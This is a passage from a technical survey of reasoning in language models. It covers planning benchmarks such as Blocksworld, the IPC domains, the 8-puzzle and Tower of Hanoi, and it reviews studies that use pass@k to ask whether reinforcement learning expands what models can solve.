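Training on new tasks can also weaken old skills. GLM-5's developers trained the model first on reasoning, then on agent tasks and then on general conversation, and found that later stages could weaken skills learned earlier. They added a final round of distillation to restore them. But when they trained on mathematics, science, code and tool use together, all four improved steadily. The loss therefore seems to depend on the order and mixture of tasks, and to be avoidable when training one model to do several things.

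Some skills may also carry over between subjects, because a model uses the same weights for every task. A model that learns to check its work in mathematics, for example, might also do so in programming. For K2-Horizon's 3.7-billion- and 7-billion-weight models, training on code worked better when it started from a version already trained on mathematics. When the developers trained the smallest model, with 0.9 billion weights, on mathematics from a late stage of mid-training, its output lost its variety. This is a serious problem for an algorithm that learns by comparing different attempts, so they switched to alternating between mathematics and code.

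## Planning tests before and after reasoning training

Reasoning models do much better than earlier models on standard planning tests, as we would expect if reinforcement learning makes models better at noticing and correcting their mistakes. But in 2025 they still failed some puzzles that look much easier, and researchers disagree about what those failures mean.

### Blocksworld before and after o1

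Valmeekam and colleagues created PlanBench because most claims about planning by language models rested on common-sense tasks, where a model can do well by recalling what people usually do. They based it on the kinds of problems used in the International Planning Competition, a contest for classical planners (search programs that find a sequence of actions from a formal description of a task).

The group has tested new models mainly on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take two to 16 steps to solve. Mystery Blocksworld is the same set with the names disguised. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared ten ordinary language models with OpenAI's new o1-preview, which it called a large reasoning model, or LRM.

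Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of the ordinary problems and one of the disguised ones. Llama 3.1 405B did best among the ordinary models, solving 376 ordinary problems and five disguised ones. Even with instructions for translating the disguised words back, GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems. A competent planner would have translated the problem, solved it and translated the answer back, so this is good evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar wording.

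The new model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Valmeekam and colleagues then disguised the problems with random strings, in case the old disguise had leaked into the training data. o1-preview solved 37.3% of these new versions, while earlier models had solved none. But it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had six to 20 blocks and shortest solutions of 20 to 40 steps. Part of that drop may come from a limit on how much o1-preview could write before answering, since its use of reasoning tokens levelled off on longer problems.

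The researchers also added an impossible condition to the goals of 100 ordinary problems. o1-preview identified 27 of them as unsolvable and returned an empty plan without explanation for 19. For the other 54 it wrote a full plan, which was necessarily wrong.

These results changed Kambhampati's position. Valmeekam and colleagues still described ordinary language models as approximate retrievers, but they called o1 an "approximate reasoner". Their remaining objections were about reliability and cost. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems in every version in about a quarter of a second each, and its answers are guaranteed to be correct. o1-preview took 40 seconds on an ordinary problem and cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4.

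Kambhampati's group preferred a system they call LLM-Modulo, in which a language model proposes plans until one passes a check by a separate program. With an ordinary language model, the system had already solved 82% of a sample of the Blocksworld problems. The group's *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) recommends o1 as a better but still fallible source of proposals for it.

### 360 harder tasks

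Five-block problems can't show how today's models compare with good planners. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test, with 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps. An expanded version of the study includes Google's 2026 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

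Each model received the formal rules, the task, and two solved examples from other domains. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. VAL, an established plan checker, tested every plan. Any valid plan counted, even if a shorter one existed. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task and 8 GiB of memory.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234, and LAMA, the usual comparison planner in earlier studies, solved 204. GPT-5 solved 205. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

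| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: rearrange blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: robots paint a pattern on a floor | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: a lift carries passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
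| Rovers: planetary rovers collect samples and take images | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban: push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: vehicles deliver packages | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's overall lead depends on the choice of domains. It beat Scorpion Maidu by 36 tasks in Childsnack and Spanner together, and trailed by 25 across the other six. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead 211 to 201. The best language model now appears to perform about as well as the best general-purpose planners on tasks of this kind, which is still a very large improvement over GPT-4.1.

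Corrêa and colleagues point out that language models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in Childsnack and Spanner. Gemini trailed in Miconic, Rovers, Sokoban and Transport, probably for different reasons. Miconic, the lift problem, is easy for the planners, which solved every task, but its plans can be very long, so a language model has many chances to make a mistake. In Sokoban, boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so one careless push can make the goal unreachable. Sokoban was hard for the planners too, and the best of them solved only 22 tasks.

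Some of the successful plans were long, including a valid lift plan of 1,729 steps from GPT-5. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, as in LeCun's formula, a plan that long would succeed about once in 35 million attempts. GPT-5 must therefore have had a far lower error rate on that task, or caught its mistakes before giving the final plan.

Gemini's reasoning can also produce valid but inefficient plans. In Blocksworld, the model often put every block on the table and built the goal from scratch, even if part of the goal was already in place. This works when any valid plan will do, but finding the shortest plan is much harder, and Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners keep a decisive advantage there.

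Kambhampati's objections about reliability and computing resources still apply. A language model can return a plan that doesn't work, so users need a checker like VAL or some other way to catch mistakes. The classical planners run on a single processor core and typically solve a task within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. A classical planner is usually the sensible choice for a company that already has a formal description of its delivery problem. Language models are more useful when no formal description exists, because they can work from an incomplete description in ordinary language.

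### Replacing the names

Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the tasks with a random string to test how much the models relied on familiar words. The classical planners' scores stayed the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 245 to 231, GPT-5's from 205 to 152, DeepSeek-R1's from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1's from 20 to 0.

A model might still recognise a famous puzzle from its structure. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. The number of tasks it solved fell from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. Recalling known puzzles can't account for most of its performance, because it would then have done much worse in the domains it didn't recognise.

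Differences of a few tasks within one domain mean little, because each model attempted each task only once. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with real ones, though there is no obvious reason random names would help.

Models seem to need less reasoning when names are meaningful. Gemini used many more reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. A model with a smaller token limit may not be able to compensate. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) limited answers to 2,048 tokens and gradually renamed the terms that describe a Blocksworld situation, such as "clear" and "on-table". Success fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40% with complete renaming. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more actions that were malformed or impossible in the current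 situation.

### Star graphs at a larger scale

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) connected Blocksworld with the star puzzle on which small networks had failed. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, they treat the table as the centre of the star and each tower of blocks as an arm. Because the prompt lists which block is on which in a scrambled order, a model has to do one look-up after another to find out what is on top of a block, much as Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks had to trace a path back from the goal.

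Those networks had to choose the first step without writing anything down, whereas Gemini 3 Pro could write out the chain first. The available summaries of its reasoning show it listing the blocks above each target and then clearing them one by one. When it succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, however long the plan was, as one would expect if it was working through the problem step by step. Its failures clustered among the attempts that used the most tokens, which suggests it was running out of tokens or losing track.

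Bohnet and colleagues report that Gemini solved some problems with more than 100 target blocks using the shortest possible plan, while two classical planners failed at around 25. But they gave the planners only 60 seconds, compared with 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. Each target block was in a separate tower, so the problems can be solved simply by removing the blocks on top of each target and then stacking the targets in order. General-purpose planners don't start with this method, whereas the model either found it or already knew it.

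Gemini's detailed results are weaker than the abstract's claim that it matches the best possible plans with "near-perfect precision". Of the problems with one target per tower, it solved about 58% and found a shortest plan for 21%. When each tower held two targets, which makes the order of clearing matter, it still solved about 58% but found a shortest plan for only 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. The model could plan at a large scale, but it was much worse at finding efficient plans when parts of the goal interfered with each other.

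### The 8-puzzle

In late 2025, *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) reported very poor results for four models on the 8-puzzle, a children's sliding puzzle. The puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three frame, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. No position needs more than 31 moves. The models attempted 50 random positions without tools.

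GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% of the puzzles on the first attempt when the prompt showed it how to search. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle under one style of prompt and none under the others. The researchers then gave the models up to three more attempts, each starting from the last valid position. GPT-5-Thinking reached 68% when it was given an explanation of its mistake and the length of the shortest solution. Its successful runs took 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens on average, and used 49 moves where 21 would have been enough.

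In the last experiment, a program listed the legal moves and updated the board, so the models only had to choose one move at a time. None of the four models solved any puzzle. Every attempt by GPT-5-Thinking ended because it returned to an earlier position.

Schepanowski and Ling interpret this as a failure of planning even when the model doesn't have to keep track of the board. But each request showed only the current board, the legal moves and the last move, so the model couldn't see which earlier positions it had to avoid or what plan it had been following. A person who forgot everything after each move would probably go round in circles too. A perfect solver would still succeed, because each move along a shortest solution brings the goal one step closer. The experiment therefore shows that the models couldn't reliably find a good move from scratch, which is a weaker finding than an inability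 to plan.

The first-attempt results are harder to dismiss. GPT-5 solved hundreds of large planning tasks but failed most of these small ones, which seems odd. One likely reason is that putting one tile in place in the 8-puzzle often moves another out of place, whereas in Childsnack a planner can deal with one child at a time. This explanation is still a guess, since the test used only 50 puzzles from one domain, but it fits GPT-5's low score on Sokoban, where the parts of the goal also interfere with each other.

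### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

The best-known negative result is from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size could be increased. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks need at least 255. The other puzzles were Blocksworld, River Crossing and a game of jumping checkers. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.

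Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On the easiest puzzles, the models that answered without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to around zero. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models also began to write less, although most were well below their output limits. The researchers concluded that these models lack general problem-solving ability for planning tasks.

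*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, objected that the test had penalised models for things other than bad reasoning. The original River Crossing tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which are impossible to solve. Large Hanoi puzzles have solutions too long for a model to write out, and one model wrote that it was stopping to keep its answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models usually got it right. However, Lawsen ran only a few trials, and programs for this puzzle are common in textbooks, so a model could write one from memory.

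The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and Apple's researchers removed those cases from a revised version of the paper, along with Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But output limits can't explain most of the Hanoi failures. By Lawsen's own estimate, a model has room to write out the solution for 12 or 13 disks, yet most models' accuracy collapsed before nine. Lawsen suggests that the models cut their answers short before reaching the limit, but that doesn't explain why, on eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40.

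Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, which kept each answer short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, struggling from four disks. The pair rarely broke the rules but often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

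In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with a four-person boat even for 100 pairs, which takes up to 200 moves. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. In the larger boat, one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so the solution repeats one routine. The smaller boat requires a less obvious sequence. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded that difficulty depended much more on how few solutions there were than on how long they were.

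### Making a plan and carrying it out

In Apple's most informative experiment, researchers gave the models the solution method for Hanoi and checkers, so the models only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes as without it. Shojaee and colleagues present this as further evidence of weak reasoning, but it also means executing the method was a bigger obstacle than finding it.

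Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but without written reasoning even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without error.

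Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, partly because models were more likely to make a mistake when they could see earlier ones. The researchers showed this by inserting wrong totals into the conversation history. The more errors they inserted, the worse the model did on turn 100, and larger models were affected too. LeCun's formula therefore overestimated these models' accuracy.

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on didn't have this problem, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made them focus on getting the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the text. But the thinking models also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers, and models without thinking also improved when the researchers removed the earlier conversation. Reinforcement learning may have helped, but the experiment can't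 separate its effect from the effect of ignoring earlier answers.

The researchers also asked models to add up many numbers in a single turn and found the longest list each could add correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written working, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't handle more than six steps, while R1 handled over 100. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its score would mean about one error in every 10,000 steps. Addition is easier than most cases because a model can add the numbers in any order, while the moves of a plan must come in sequence.

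These results suggest that the models of early 2025 collapsed on Hanoi mainly because of failures in execution. GPT-5's trouble with the 8-puzzle is harder to explain that way, because the solutions are at most 31 moves long. Its invalid moves show that it sometimes lost track of the board, but it also had to find the solution without being given a method that avoids search.

### Did reinforcement learning cause the improvement?

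OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues write that GPT-5's training for reasoning is the likely cause. The timing supports this explanation, since scores on planning tests had improved slowly for two years, then rose sharply with the first reasoning model. The gain was also large on disguised problems, where remembering familiar text better should help least.

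But GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 differ in more than one way, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about their size and training data to separate the possible causes. The prompt also asked for only the plan, which discouraged GPT-4.1 from writing out any working, while GPT-5 reasons before it answers. Some of the gap may therefore come from the use of written steps, which, according to theory, would help even without new training. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. Both are reasoning models, so having reasoning training can't by itself explain the difference. Google may have used more or better reinforcement learning for the later model, or started from a better base model.

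Apple's matched pairs come closer to a fair comparison. At medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better even when the others could use the same total number of tokens over several attempts, which suggests that the advantage doesn't come only from writing more. But the Claude 3.7 Sonnet pair is one model with its thinking switched on or off, so it shows the value of using long reasoning but not where the ability came from. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base model, but R1's further training included imitation of worked reasoning as well as reinforcement learning.

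The most direct evidence comes from a study that trained a language model on planning problems. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) first trained the model to imitate correct plans of 3 to 16 steps, using 4,000 examples per domain. The model then did poorly on longer plans, new domains and problems with disguised names. They tried several remedies, including having the model write out its working and practise correcting inserted mistakes, and found reinforcement learning the most effective. On problems needing 17 to 32 steps, it raised the share of valid plans by 7% and the share of plans in which every action was possible by 9%.

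Those gains are far smaller than the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. In training, a valid plan earned a reward of 1, and an invalid plan earned partial credit for the longest unbroken run of actions it shared with a reference plan. If the reference was A, B, C, D, E, F, G and the model wrote A, B, B, C, E, F, G, the shared run E, F, G earned 3/7. Huang and colleagues used partial credit because complete successes were too rare to learn from. But partial credit also rewarded the model for resembling the reference plan, so the method wasn't pure trial and error, and part of the improvement may have come from a form of imitation.

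## Repeated-sampling studies: new abilities or more reliable old ones?

Most planning tests give a model one attempt at each task. If its score rises after reinforcement learning, the model may have learned to solve tasks it couldn't solve before, or it may have become more reliable at tasks it already solved occasionally. One way to tell is to give both the base model and the trained model many attempts at each task and check whether the trained model solves any that the base model can't.

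### Counting any success

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k independent attempts include a success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems in a test.

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. It scores 1% at k = 1 and 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%, at k = 256. Reinforcement learning then produces a model that solves half the problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest. This model scores 45% at k = 1 and 50% at k = 256. The trained model is far better for anyone who needs an answer on the first attempt, but the base model scores higher from k = 69 onward, so it is better for anyone who can make that many attempts and check the answers automatically.

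Researchers estimate pass@k by drawing a fixed number of attempts and calculating how often a random k of them would include a success. If two of 256 attempts at a problem are correct, a random 128 of them will miss both about 25% of the time, so pass@128 for that problem is about 75%.

A model's reasoning boundary is the set of problems it solves at least once within a large, stated number of attempts. In the example, training made the model much more reliable but shrank its boundary at 256 attempts from about 92% of the problems to half of them.

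### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B) with versions that other researchers had trained using GRPO. The six tests ranged from school arithmetic to the AIME contest. Each base model received the same prompt as its trained version, with no solved examples.

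The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate questions in mathematics and science, the 32B base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also tested models from two stronger training recipes, which began with a lead of nearly 30% but eventually fell behind. Tests of programming and of mathematics with diagrams gave similar curves.

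A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. In the school arithmetic test, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had sound reasoning for five of six problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The base models were therefore not just guessing, although six contest problems are a small sample.

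Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models already contained all of the trained models' reasoning paths. As part of their evidence, they found that the base model gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, which looked like the solutions the base model itself was most likely to write. But they tested this with 16 solutions to each of two problems, far too few to support a claim about all reasoning paths.

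Yue and colleagues had better evidence that the boundary shrinks as training goes on. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Reduced variety explains some of this drop, because 256 similar attempts are less likely to include a correct answer than 256 different ones. When they made the trained model's sampling more random, to match the base model's variety, it improved slightly but still did worse than the base model.

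Even on this pessimistic account, reinforcement learning still had much room to improve. Yue and colleagues tested six algorithms, including GRPO and PPO, and each produced a model whose pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A method that made the base model's existing solutions perfectly reliable would have closed that gap.

DeepSeek had distilled DeepSeek-R1 into Qwen2.5-Math-7B by training the smaller model to imitate R1's solutions. Unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning, the distilled model stayed well above the base model across the whole curve. Yue and colleagues concluded that imitation can teach a model new reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher, while reinforcement learning is limited to what the model already has. The comparison doesn't show that imitation is the better source of new reasoning in general, because R1 is a far larger model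 and its own skill came partly from reinforcement learning.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With 1,024 random guesses, someone would have about a 64% chance of guessing the answer to a given problem at least once, so a high pass@1024 on this contest is weak evidence of reasoning.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. The researchers used a small reasoning model as the judge because reading hundreds of thousands of solutions by hand would be impractical. The model judged each chain of thought several times, and they reported results for three rules: accept the chain if any, most, or all of the verdicts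 are favourable.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning on 17,000 mathematics problems. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. When attempts counted only if the reasoning was also correct, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The lead was larger on the 2025 contest, which took place after the base model's training data ended, so the base model couldn't have memorised the solutions.

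The other tests gave less support. On two easier sets, the base model could reason its way to most answers given enough attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement even under the stricter rule. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because the model was trained only on problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva has many physics questions with free-form answers.

The result depends on the judge, which might reject sound reasoning because base models often write untidy solutions that are hard to follow. To check for this, Wen and colleagues read cases in which a model sometimes got the right answer but the judge rejected every chain of thought. They agreed that the errors were serious. But Yue and colleagues found sound reasoning by a base model on most of the hard AIME 2024 problems they checked. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a few disputed solutions could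 noticeably change the gap.

Programming avoids most of this difficulty, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Wen and colleagues compared a 7B model that had learned from R1's solutions with AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. AceReason was clearly ahead on most of six editions of a programming test, at up to 1,024 attempts. Another model trained from the same starting point also kept its lead, and the difference came entirely from medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had reported the usual crossing for coding models, including one that also started from a distilled model. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always produce the crossing, which probably depends on the training recipe and the difficulty of the test.

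### What happens to individual problems

Average pass@k can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that this usually happens. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 epochs, with eight rollouts per problem. Nearly all the improvement in first-attempt accuracy came in the first five epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

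Their explanation starts from the formula for pass@k. If one of eight rollouts is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is almost 100%. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable but can't raise pass@256. It can lower pass@256 on other problems, because it makes the model's output less varied. Pass@256 has much room to improve only on problems with no correct rollouts.

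Standard GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong attempt a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group's average, so training made every failed attempt less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests when they trained only on problems with no correct attempts, and fell when they trained only on problems with many correct attempts.

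Chen and colleagues also followed 976 test problems through ordinary training. The base model had failed all 256 attempts at 265 of them. By the end of training, the model could solve 38 of those 265, but it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 it could solve before. They interpret the 38 as new abilities that the average hides.

Many of the 38 gains could be luck. If a model has a steady 0.5% chance of solving a problem, 256 attempts will all fail about 28% of the time, and the next 256 will probably include a success. Chen and colleagues worked out how to test for this. If the success rate hasn't changed, a single success is equally likely to fall in the first batch or the second, so five successes would all fall in the second only 3% of the time. Three of the 38 gained problems had five or more correct attempts after training, while 32 of the 152 lost problems had five or more before training.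 If training had changed nothing, gains and losses this large would be about equally common, so many of the losses must be real, but the evidence for real gains is much weaker.

Chen and colleagues then weighted each problem by how much pass@k could still rise with more training on it. The resulting model was still much more accurate than the base model on the first attempt, and it matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four tests. It scored 78.5% on one of the harder tests, the same as the base model, and 81.1% on Minerva, where the base model scored 80.9%. Its only large gain was on AIME 2025, from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30. The method seems to do more to prevent losses in pass@k than to expand the range of problems the model can solve.

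Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, tried to identify which problems a model can no longer solve after reinforcement learning. Zhou sorted problems by how often the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved them. The most vulnerable were problems the base model solved in fewer than 10% of attempts but had a better than 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. After GRPO training, pass@256 on this group fell by 39 points.

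Zhou's explanation is that the model loses rare solutions before training can reinforce them. When the model rarely solves a problem, most groups of rollouts contain no success, so it learns nothing from them. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same weights and may eliminate the rare solutions.

The size of the effect is uncertain because Zhou's counts are inconsistent, with an average of 654 lost problems in the vulnerable group but only 201 overall. Chen and colleagues' results point in the same direction, since the base model had solved 120 of their 152 lost problems at most four times in 256 attempts. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the pattern, because problems a model rarely solves are also the most likely to go unsolved by chance.

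To protect rare solutions, Zhou kept the model close to its original behaviour on problems where eight attempts by the base model had all failed, and used ordinary GRPO on the rest. On a test of olympiad-level mathematics, the results were:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After GRPO with protection | 29.0% | 73.0% |

Zhou held the model back on problems with no successes, whereas Chen and colleagues trained hardest on them. Both methods improved pass@256 compared with ordinary training, so developers can avoid at least some of the losses. It isn't clear that either explanation is right.

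### A longer run and a little teaching

Yue and colleagues left open whether reinforcement learning on a larger scale would eventually enable a model to solve problems that its base model cannot. The Ring-Zero project tested a model with a trillion parameters, about 30 times as many as the largest in their study. Tang and colleagues found that early in its training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They concluded that reinforcement learning first discovers solutions that the base model practically never produced, then makes the model more reliable at using them. If so, both sides of the debate were partly right, and studies that compare only the start and end of a run can miss the shift from discovery to reliability.

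Tang and colleagues show this result as a curve without giving pass@1024 scores, so it is hard to judge how far the boundary moved. Some of the early rise also has a simpler explanation. The developers let the model's answers grow from 4,000 tokens to 64,000 during the first training stage, and they rewarded it for finishing in a set format. A model that learns to complete its answers will solve more problems even if it learns no new methods. Tang and colleagues describe pre-training as a rigid upper limit, since reinforcement learning can't supply a mathematical concept missing from the training text. By "discovery" they mean bringing out abilities already latent in the base model.

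Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, extended the boundary by adding some outside help. They worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion weights and repeated the following cycle three times:

1. Sample up to 256 attempts at each training problem to find out which ones the model rarely or never solves.
2. Train the model to imitate a teacher's worked solutions to 20 to 43 problems near that limit.
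3. Run GRPO on problems chosen to include hard ones while keeping enough that the model can sometimes solve.

Averaged over three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points compared with the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

This is a large gain from very few examples, but the title overstates reinforcement learning's role. The new solutions came from a teacher, much as in distillation. Cai and colleagues argue that the teacher's examples made some problems solvable and reinforcement learning then made the solutions reliable. They may be right, but they didn't report how the models did after imitation alone, so their comparison can't separate the two effects.

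Some of the baseline scores are also surprisingly low. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, is a reasoning model that Wen and colleagues trusted as their judge. Yet in this study it solved only 16.7% of the AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts, while the older Qwen2.5-7B solved 40%. Its answers may have exceeded the test's length limit or been in the wrong format. If so, some of the gain could come from learning to give answers that the verifier could parse.

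### Agents that search for information

In all these studies, the model answers without outside information. An agent can also look things up, and some questions require it to use one result to decide what to look for next. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", the agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so repeating the first search many times won't help.

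Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, proposed PASS@(k,T) to measure this. It is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use up to T rounds of search. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained two versions on the same 200 questions. One imitated expert solutions, while the other learned by GRPO with a reward for the right answer. Each model then made 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five searches per attempt. The mathematics problems, which allowed no searches, served as a control. The table gives the number of questions solved at least once:

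| 100 questions of each kind | Base | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent questions, the base model did slightly better with one attempt, at 36% against 34% for the model trained by reinforcement learning, but it fell behind after about four attempts. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, while imitation reduced it.

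A lead of four questions is too small to support that conclusion. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved five questions that the base model didn't, and failed one that the base model solved. If training had no effect and each of these six differences were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. Differences of this size can easily appear. In mathematics, the imitation-trained model scored five points above the base model, though its training examples were all about searching. A checkpoint saved 150 steps before the end of the same reinforcement learning run solved 78 of the dependent questions, only one more than the base model.

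The difference between the two trained models is harder to dismiss. The one trained by reinforcement learning solved nine dependent questions that the imitation-trained one failed, and the reverse happened only once. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The imitation-trained model may have solved fewer partly because its searches varied less. In 64 attempts at a question, it used about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. But there was only one training run of each kind, and another run might give a different result.

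Zhai and colleagues also examined the five questions that only the model trained by reinforcement learning solved. The base model usually found the right name with its first search but failed to use it to write a useful second search. The trained model's first searches were nearly the same, but it made better use of the results. This is a small example of choosing a step because of its place in a plan. Neither model benefited from more than about two searches, so training hadn't taught the agent to carry out longer plans.

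### What many attempts can show

No finite number of failures proves that a model lacks an ability. Cai and colleagues calculate that if 256 independent attempts all fail, we can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1.2%. After 1,024 failures, the limit is about 0.3%. A problem outside a model's boundary at 256 attempts may therefore be one it solves once in a thousand attempts.

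Allowing unlimited attempts doesn't fix this. Zhai and colleagues formally define the boundary as everything a model could solve with unlimited attempts. But a standard language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so it would eventually write every possible solution, and all models would have practically the same boundary. Yue and colleagues similarly note that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct answer. Most of these studies also exclude the least likely tokens when sampling, which makes some solutions impossible to generate, so the measured boundary depends on this setting too.

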